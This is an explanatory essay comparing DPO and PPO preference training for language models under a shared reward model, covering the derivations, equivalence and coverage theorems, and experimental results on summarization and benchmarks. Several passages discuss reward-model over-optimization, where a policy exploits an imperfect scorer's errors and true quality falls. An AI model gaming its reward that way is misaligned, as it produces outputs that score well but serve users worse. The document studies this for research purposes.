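# DPO and PPO compared under a shared reward model: what drives the gap and what it says about inherited bias

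## What do DPO and PPO take from a reward model, and what can a comparison hold fixed?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two methods for training a language model on preferences, which are judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers apply them after the model has learned to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses. Training on preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback often comes from another model and DPO does not use reinforcement learning.

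*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO as a general algorithm for reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) showed how to pursue the objective that PPO serves in RLHF with a loss much like an ordinary classifier's. DPO spread quickly, and the chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* in Lambert's RLHF textbook lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

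Researchers have disagreed about whether DPO or PPO gives the better model, and why. The answer also affects how we compare the bias each method passes on to the model it trains. PPO trains a language model against a reward model, or scorer, which gives every response a numerical score. These scores have biases. For example, a long answer may score higher than a short one that is just as good. Scorer bias here means the part of a score that depends on a feature such as length when quality is equal. Bias transfer means how much that feature changes in the trained model's outputs when the scorer's bias toward it changes. To compare bias transfer between DPO and PPO, an experimenter has to give both methods the same scorer. The best-known comparisons instead give them the same preference data.

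### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). To get from such labels to scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

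$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

A reward model $r_\phi$ is an estimate of this hidden score. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises

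$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

a loss that falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's.

The language model under training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

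$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the trained and reference policies agree and grows as the trained policy drifts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

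### One step of PPO

PPO treats a response as a series of actions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token.

In each round of PPO, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts (on-policy sampling). The reward model scores each finished response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty, $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the score.

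One number for a whole response does not show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains another network alongside the policy, the value function $V$, to predict from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. Comparing successive predictions gives an error at every token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is whatever reward arrives at that token. The advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights, $\delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants no greater than 1. A positive advantage means that things went better from this token on than the value function had predicted.

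Then comes the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good token's probability, or lowering a bad token's, by more than 20%. The clip acts as a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it does so without the heavy second-order computation of earlier methods. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. After several passes over the batch, PPO discards the responses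 and samples new ones.

The clip restrains how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, but many small updates can still take it far from where it started. The KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference policy throughout training.

### The DPO loss and one step of DPO

DPO starts from the objective above and removes the reward model by algebra. In the derivation, $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a policy to the reference policy, meaning the log-probability of response $y$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The log-ratio is $h^*$ for the best policy $\pi^*$ and $h_\theta$ for the policy being trained.

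1. The best policy for a reward $r$ is $\;\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\;r(x,y) = \beta\,[h^*(y) + \log Z(x)]$.
3. In the Bradley-Terry formula $Z(x)$ cancels: $\;p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big)$.
4. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the loss, $\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\big]$.

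Lambert derives the closed form for $\pi^*$ step by step in *Lecture 6*. Dividing the objective for a given prompt by $\beta$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. This optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled according to its reward. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better one has 88% of the probability under $\pi^*$ when $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$.

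The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The cancellation is useful because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the cancellation loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

A DPO step is short. The training code takes a stored pair, computes the log-probability of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy, forms the two log-ratios, multiplies their difference by $\beta$ and applies the logistic loss. At the start of training the policies are identical, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The update then moves the parameters in the direction

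$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(y)$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is the score that the policy assigns through its log-ratio to the reference policy. The weight in front starts at one half and shrinks once the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. The term inside the brackets that lowers the probability of the rejected response is the negative gradient. DPO's update uses no sampling and no value function.

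On paper, then, both methods aim at the same policy, though their optima part once the assumptions behind the derivation fail.

### What information reaches each method

PPO gets a score from the reward model for every new response, and the size of the score matters, since doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving $\beta$. When a response is unlike anything in the preference pairs the reward model was trained on, its score is an extrapolation, and PPO trains on that score too.

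Offline DPO, which is DPO on a fixed set of pairs, learns only which of two stored responses won. In its standard form it uses no reward model. Lambert points out that, with no reward model to rate the responses, DPO treats every pair in the data with equal weight, so that a near-tie carries the same label as a rout. (The weight in the gradient does vary from pair to pair, but it reflects the policy's current ranking and not the labeller's confidence.)

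A reward model can still influence DPO if it supplies the preference labels. If the experimenter always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, the labels record only the order of the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 5 produce the same label. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, labelled pairs this way with a gold model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement in a simulated experiment. They note that such labels are miscalibrated because they leave out the gold model's confidence. The experimenter can instead draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) do in part of their experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Over many pairs, the size of the gap then affects how often the higher-scoring response is marked as chosen, although each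 label still carries only one bit.

DPO can also train on new responses from the current policy. Semi-online DPO refreshes the pairs with these responses periodically, and online DPO does so at every step. The new pairs need labels, and Lambert mentions a variant, Discriminator-Guided DPO, in which a reward model regularly relabels the newly generated responses. Online DPO is useful in experiments because it separates two features that PPO usually combines, training on the policy's own responses and using the size of the reward. It keeps the first but, like offline DPO, uses only which response in a pair is preferred, not by how much.

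### KL divergence as a budget

A fair comparison also has to measure how strongly each method optimized the policy. Most of the controlled studies use the KL divergence from the reference policy. Training steps are not comparable, since a PPO step and a DPO step are different operations.

The practice comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a gold model to label pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and later fell. This fall in true quality, when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect score, is called over-optimization. The gold score under PPO followed the curve $d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the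 same curve fits DPO and its relatives, which train no proxy, with half the error of a quadratic fit. That paper uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the square root. They study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and prove that a policy with KL divergence $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ in average reward. A KL divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most $2s$, and doubling that limit requires a KL divergence of 8. The gain also has a separate ceiling that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data, so past some point increasing the KL divergence brings no further gain.

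KL also has the practical advantage that an experimenter can measure it for any policy, however it was trained. Matching $\beta$ is no substitute for measuring KL, because the same value can leave the two methods at different distances from the reference policy. Lambert explains that in DPO the data and $\beta$ together determine the policy that training moves toward, whereas online reinforcement learning applies the penalty to each fresh sample. Rafailov and colleagues ask for reward and KL to be considered together, since a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not obviously an improvement.

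KL is therefore a good measure of drift, but it is a doubtful measure of how much different methods optimize. Gao and colleagues, whose paper made the measure popular, compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They found that PPO used far more KL for the same improvement. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. A comparison at equal KL is thus best read as showing how much quality each method gets for the same drift.

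### Three designs

Experimenters have compared DPO and PPO in three ways, which differ mainly in the scorer (whatever supplies the scores or labels).

In the shared-labels design, both methods start from the same preference pairs. DPO trains on them directly, while PPO trains against a reward model fitted to them. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this design in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, with the same 13-billion-parameter starting model, the same pairs (at most 60,908 per dataset) and prompts from the same dataset. They note that the two methods use equal amounts of labelled data, but that PPO also uses responses it generates during training. DPO needs less computation because it doesn't train a reward model or generate responses. The design suits a developer who has a dataset and must choose a method. It is less suited to studying inherited bias, because any bias that enters when the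 reward model is fitted can reach only the PPO policy.

The shared-gold-labeller design replaces the human judges with a gold model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold model to relabel existing pairs. The offline method trained on those labels, the online method trained against a 770-million-parameter proxy fitted to them, and the gold model judged the results. Unlike a design that only shares labels, this one has a known standard of truth. The two methods still learn from different scorers, because the offline policy is trained directly on the gold model's labels and the online policy on the proxy's approximation of them. The online method is also not PPO. Tang and colleagues use the same loss for both methods, a relative of DPO with a squared error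 in place of the logistic function, and change only where the responses come from. They avoided PPO because it is built for on-policy samples, with no clear way to run it offline, and because they did not want the complications of a value function. They match KL but not compute. Since both methods use the same loss, the warning about comparing different algorithms by KL applies less here than it would to a comparison of PPO and DPO.

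In the shared-scorer design, one reward model labels the pairs for DPO and also scores the samples for PPO or another online method. The original DPO paper includes an early example, in which models continued film reviews in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label DPO's pairs and gave the same classifier's output to one of their PPO variants as its reward. They trained each method at several strengths of the KL constraint and plotted reward against KL for all the runs. The shared-scorer design is the only one of the three in which a bias in the same scorer can reach both policies, though it reaches offline DPO through the ranking of each pair and PPO through numerical rewards.

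| | Shared labels | Shared gold labeller | Shared scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Same for both methods | Same, with the gold model's labels | Only DPO needs pairs; the scorer labels them |
| Prompts | Same, unless PPO gets extra ones | Same | Same, if the experimenter arranges it |
| Scorer | Different: labels for DPO, a fitted reward model for PPO | Different, with a common origin: gold labels offline, a proxy online | Same reward model |
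| Number of samples | Not fixed; PPO generates new responses | Not fixed; the online method generates new responses | Fixed only if DPO's pairs use as many responses as PPO samples |
| KL divergence | Usually not matched | Measured, with results read at equal KL | Can be matched, or varied and plotted |
| Compute | Not fixed; DPO is cheaper | Not fixed | Not fixed by the design |

*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026) contains the clearest statement of what a like-for-like test of reward-model methods requires, although it concerns a different algorithm. DDO-RM scores a small set of candidate responses with a reward model and trains the policy toward a distribution that favours the high scorers. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues tested it only against DPO, and they say this is not the final comparison because DPO does not use the reward model that DDO-RM relies on. They say the clean test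 would compare DDO-RM with PPO, using the same reward model, the same prompts and the same budget of generated responses.

That standard concerns two methods that both use a reward model. To extend it to DPO, the reward model must first label DPO's pairs, and the budget must include the responses used to make them. Even when both methods use the same number of responses, offline DPO's are all collected before training begins, while PPO's come from a policy that changes during training.

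## Why would two methods with the same objective give different models?

If PPO and DPO pursue the same objective and in theory share the same best policy, any difference between the models they produce must come from a theoretical condition that fails in practice. Most proofs compare DPO with an idealised two-stage procedure, called RLHF in this literature, which fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then finds the policy that exactly maximises the objective. PPO only approximates the second stage.

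### Conditions under which the methods agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for expecting no gap. Its proof uses a reward class, the set of scoring functions that the reward model could represent with some setting of its parameters, and a policy class, the set of policies that the language model could represent. Every policy also defines a scoring function, which scores a response by its log-probability. The key assumption is that the policies define exactly the scoring functions in the reward class.

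Leaving the reference policy aside, the argument has two steps.

1. Reward-model training looks for the scoring function that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs. DPO minimises the same loss on the same pairs, over the scoring functions that policies define. Since the two sets match, both searches end at the same function.
2. RLHF then looks for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the ideal policy for that function. DPO's policy is already that ideal policy, so RLHF arrives at it too.

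With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the policies that would minimise the loss if any policy were allowed. The result holds for any number of pairs, however narrow their range. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, finds the same equivalence when both methods gather new comparisons in every round, again assuming exact optimization.

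Swamy and colleagues argue from information theory that a reward model fitted to human preferences can lose information about them but cannot add any. Its labels for new responses from the policy contain no new human judgement either. On this view, using a reward model and on-policy sampling should at best match training directly on the preferences.

### Responses that no pair contains

The pairs in a dataset cover only a tiny part of what a language model could write, and the two methods can treat the rest differently. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot find. The theorem assumes that PPO exactly maximises its objective, using a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible. The proof of the first half reverses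 the DPO derivation. Substituting PPO's policy into the DPO loss gives the reward model's own loss, which is already at its minimum. The proof of the second half uses an example with three possible responses and a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| Probability of | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
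| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference policy gives both the same probability, so the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. A policy that gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89 has the same loss as one that gives them 10/11, 1/11 and 0, although the first policy produces $y_3$, which was never compared with another response, 89% of the time. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, however the remaining probability is divided between $y_1$ and $y_3$. PPO cannot move probability to $y_3$, because its optimal policy only rescales the reference probabilities, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

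The example is consistent with the equivalence theorem because it breaks the theorem's assumption that the policy and reward classes match. A policy that gives $y_3$ any probability has an infinite implicit reward for it, and no ordinary reward model outputs infinity. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF would fail in the same way if its learned reward for $y_3$ could grow without limit.

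A reference probability of exactly zero is also a special case, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Kang proves that if rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the optimal policy multiplies any response's reference probability by at most $e^{2B/\beta}$. For $B = 1$, this factor is about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 485 million when $\beta = 0.1$. So when the KL penalty is weak, a response that the reference policy almost never gives can still dominate the optimal policy's output if the reward model overrates it. Xu and colleagues accept that PPO can exploit such errors.

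The example also doesn't show whether training would reach the bad policy. Suppose each response had its own logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability. A gradient step on the pair would raise the logit of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, and the probability of $y_3$ would never rise. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so a step on one pair changes the probabilities of other responses. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. For one response that the data did not cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncovered responses too, but the KL penalty kept their probability low under PPO.

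### The coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues object that the three-response example allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong. It also assumes that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, which would require an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. They construct a failure without either feature. The reference policy still covers only $y_1$ and $y_2$, but DPO's implicit reward is lower than the true reward by only a small amount $\delta$ on both. The policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are then $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times their ideal values, and the missing probability, $1 - e^{-\delta/\beta}$, goes to $y_3$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 9.5%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the objective that DPO was meant to maximise is minus infinity. More labels for the pair would not help, because the difference between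 the two implicit rewards is already exactly right.

They use this to derive what each method needs from its data. They assume the responses in the pairs come from the reference policy, and measure coverage by how much more often another policy might give a response than the reference policy does.

- DPO needs global coverage. For every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \le C_{\text{glo}}$. 
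- RLHF needs only local coverage. The ratio has to stay below a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The learned reward must also have a limit, $|\hat r| \le R'$.

The limit on the reward keeps the RLHF policy close to the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the average reward by at most $2R'$. If the KL divergence from the reference policy exceeded $2R'/\beta$, the penalty would outweigh that gain and the reference policy would do better on the objective. DPO's divergence has no such limit, because nothing bounds its implicit reward on responses outside the data.

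When the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most on the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF. The local constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than the global constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, but both can be enormous for real language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some 50-token response must have a probability of at most $50{,}000^{-50}$, or about $10^{-235}$, under the reference policy, so covering every policy is not feasible. Song and colleagues note that even the local constant can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. These are upper bounds on the shortfall, so a smaller bound for RLHF does not guarantee a better policy in any given case.

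The hybrid method HyPO offers a test of whether DPO does worse because it controls KL divergence poorly. HyPO keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels or reward model. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% as judged by GPT-4, against 42.2% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 27.1, against 44.9 for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 50.5% for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO. HyPO still fell short of the win rate that earlier work had reported for PPO, so poor control of the KL divergence seems to explain part of DPO's disadvantage on this task, but not all of it.

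### When one class of models cannot represent the truth

The equivalence theorem requires the reward class and policy class to match. In practice they may not, because a developer may pair a small reward model with a large policy or train only some of the policy's layers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which method then does better, assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimization. Performance here means a policy's true reward minus the KL penalty.

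| Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Can the reward class represent the true reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| No | Yes | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| Yes | No | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No, and the classes match | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class contains the other | Either can win |

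When the policy class is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then picks the best policy available. DPO picks the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the preference labels. If no available policy predicts them perfectly, the best predictor need not be the policy with the highest value. Online DPO does not reliably remove this disadvantage, even with sampling designed to bring its updates closer to RLHF's. If the reward class is limited instead, the reward model is inaccurate, and RLHF optimises the policy for that inaccurate reward. DPO avoids this problem by learning from the labels directly.

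Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment that started from GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and worse when the reward model was weak. When neither was weak, multiplying the reward by a larger factor widened RLHF's advantage. Their theory predicts this too, because the approximation that links online DPO to the RLHF objective gets worse as rewards grow.

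Which of these cases is typical? Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, because it has more to learn. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so for each unfinished response it needs an estimate $q^*$ of the reward still within reach:

$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(y_{\le t}, s)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

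Here $s$ is the next token, and at the end of the response $q^*$ equals the true reward. Each value of $q^*$ depends on every continuation that the reference policy might produce, so $q^*$ can be complicated even when the reward is simple. By this argument, RLHF should win more often than DPO, but it can fail to do so if the reward model is much smaller than the policy or was trained on poor data.

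### A gap between matched models

Swamy and colleagues also tried to meet their theorem's conditions in an experiment, to see whether the gap would disappear. They used the TL;DR summaries and Pythia, a family of open language models. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same 92,900 pairs. The reward model had just one extra layer.

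For the online arm, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. Both arms used the DPO loss with the same settings. There was no PPO run, and the reward model's scores were used only to pick the best and worst summaries, so the experiment cannot show the effect of PPO's numerical rewards. The two arms also shared labels rather than a scorer. Because the online samples came from the starting policy in one batch, the method is closer to a single round of semi-online DPO than to online DPO.

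A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass over the pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
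| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting model and number of updates, the online arm scored about six points higher at both sizes. One offline pass followed by one online pass scored seven points higher than two passes of offline DPO. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the data, they found a gap of 10 to 12 points at every size.

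They then considered five explanations and found each wanting.

Tang and colleagues favour the view that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply with the information argument, which is that the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained only on the original pairs.

The coverage explanation is that offline methods fail to stay near the reference policy. This probably contributes to the gap, but both arms used the same regularisation, and adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap.

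The gap does not seem to arise because online training is an easier optimization problem. Both arms used the same loss and number of samples. If extra samples made the search easier, adding more should have raised the win rate, but nearly tripling the online training set with new prompts barely changed it.

*Reward models can make use of more varied data.* A test of this hypothesis used a narrow dataset, built from the fine-tuned model's own summaries and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.

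One possible explanation is that reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses, and experiments support this. A standard reward model picked better summaries from a set of samples than DPO's implicit reward did. But it was also more accurate on held-out pairs like those it was trained on, which leaves open why it learned better from the same data.

The case against the first explanation is weaker than it looks. The information argument shows that on-policy samples add no human judgements, but they could still help a finite training run by concentrating its updates on responses the policy actually gives. The narrow dataset offers some support for this, because its offline pairs already came from the starting policy, and online DPO from that policy did no better than offline DPO.

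### Learning to judge and learning to write

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They call this a generation-verification gap, meaning that the reward function is simpler than the policy that maximises it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the available data is enough to learn a good, simple reward function. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. The advantage would disappear if there were enough preference pairs to determine the right policy everywhere.

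In best-of-$n$ sampling, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was about as useful to a 6.9-billion-parameter policy as a reward model of the policy's own size, which suggests that judging these summaries does not require a large network. The researchers also predicted that the gap would close on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing, and tested this in two ways using the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

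In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, compared with 23.2% after a further online round. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging a summary this way would require knowing the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, compared with 0.352 after a further online round and 0.358 after a second offline pass.

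Both predictions came true, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer possible responses for the data to miss when summaries are two words long, so the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries and may have been inaccurate. If it was, Shi and colleagues' analysis would also predict no advantage for the online method.

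Shi and colleagues do prove that the favoured mechanism can occur. In their example a model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. A reward model can take advantage of that simplicity. The policy, when choosing the first token, also has to allow for the reward that the second will bring, and this makes its target depend on many features. With $n$ pairs, and ignoring constants and minor factors,

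$$\text{reward-model error} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO error} \gtrsim \frac{d}{n}$$

With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 100,000 pairs, the two expressions come to about 0.03 and 0.1. With 10 million pairs they are 0.003 and 0.001, and the formulas no longer show which method is ahead. The proof also assumes that the reward model is trained with a penalty favouring solutions with few features, and the ordinary reward-model loss has no such penalty. In a test on GPT-2-large with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models did predict preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

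### From exact optimization to a training run

The equivalence theorem, Xu and colleagues' theorem and the table of cases from Shi and colleagues all assume exact optimisation. They describe the policies that minimise a loss or maximise an objective, but give little information about which policy a training run will reach. The coverage bounds and the two-token example are somewhat closer to practice because they allow for errors in the learned reward, but they still assume that the RLHF policy exactly maximises that reward. None of these proofs includes PPO's clip, its value function or a limit on the number of updates, so a proof that RLHF beats DPO applies to PPO only to the extent that PPO gets close to the maximum.

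The experiments on Pythia do involve ordinary, imperfect training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that this is unlikely to explain the gap, since the imperfection is the same in both arms. Both arms did use the same loss and settings, but they trained on different pairs. The best and worst of 25 samples may differ more clearly than two summaries from the original dataset, so the same number of updates could achieve more. Offline DPO could also still learn from its own data after one pass, since a second pass raised the smaller model's win rate by 2.5 points.

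## How large is the gap when both methods learn from the same preference pairs?

Theory doesn't settle which method should do better, or by how much. In 2024, Ivison et al. and Xu et al. each trained models with both methods on the same preference pairs and concluded that PPO was better. Ivison et al. found an average lead of 0.7 points out of 100 on general benchmarks, while Xu et al. found much larger leads on some safety and programming tests. The models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones.

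### Five datasets and one starting model

For each of five preference datasets, Ivison and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, both starting from TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The reward model for PPO also had 13 billion parameters. The datasets were StackExchange (pairs built from votes on web answers), Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF (human judgements of chatbot responses), and Nectar and UltraFeedback (judgements by AI models). Chatbot Arena supplied 20,465 pairs and the others 60,908 each.

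They tested the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table's first two columns of numbers are averages over the categories, and the rest are PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Overall | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
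| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

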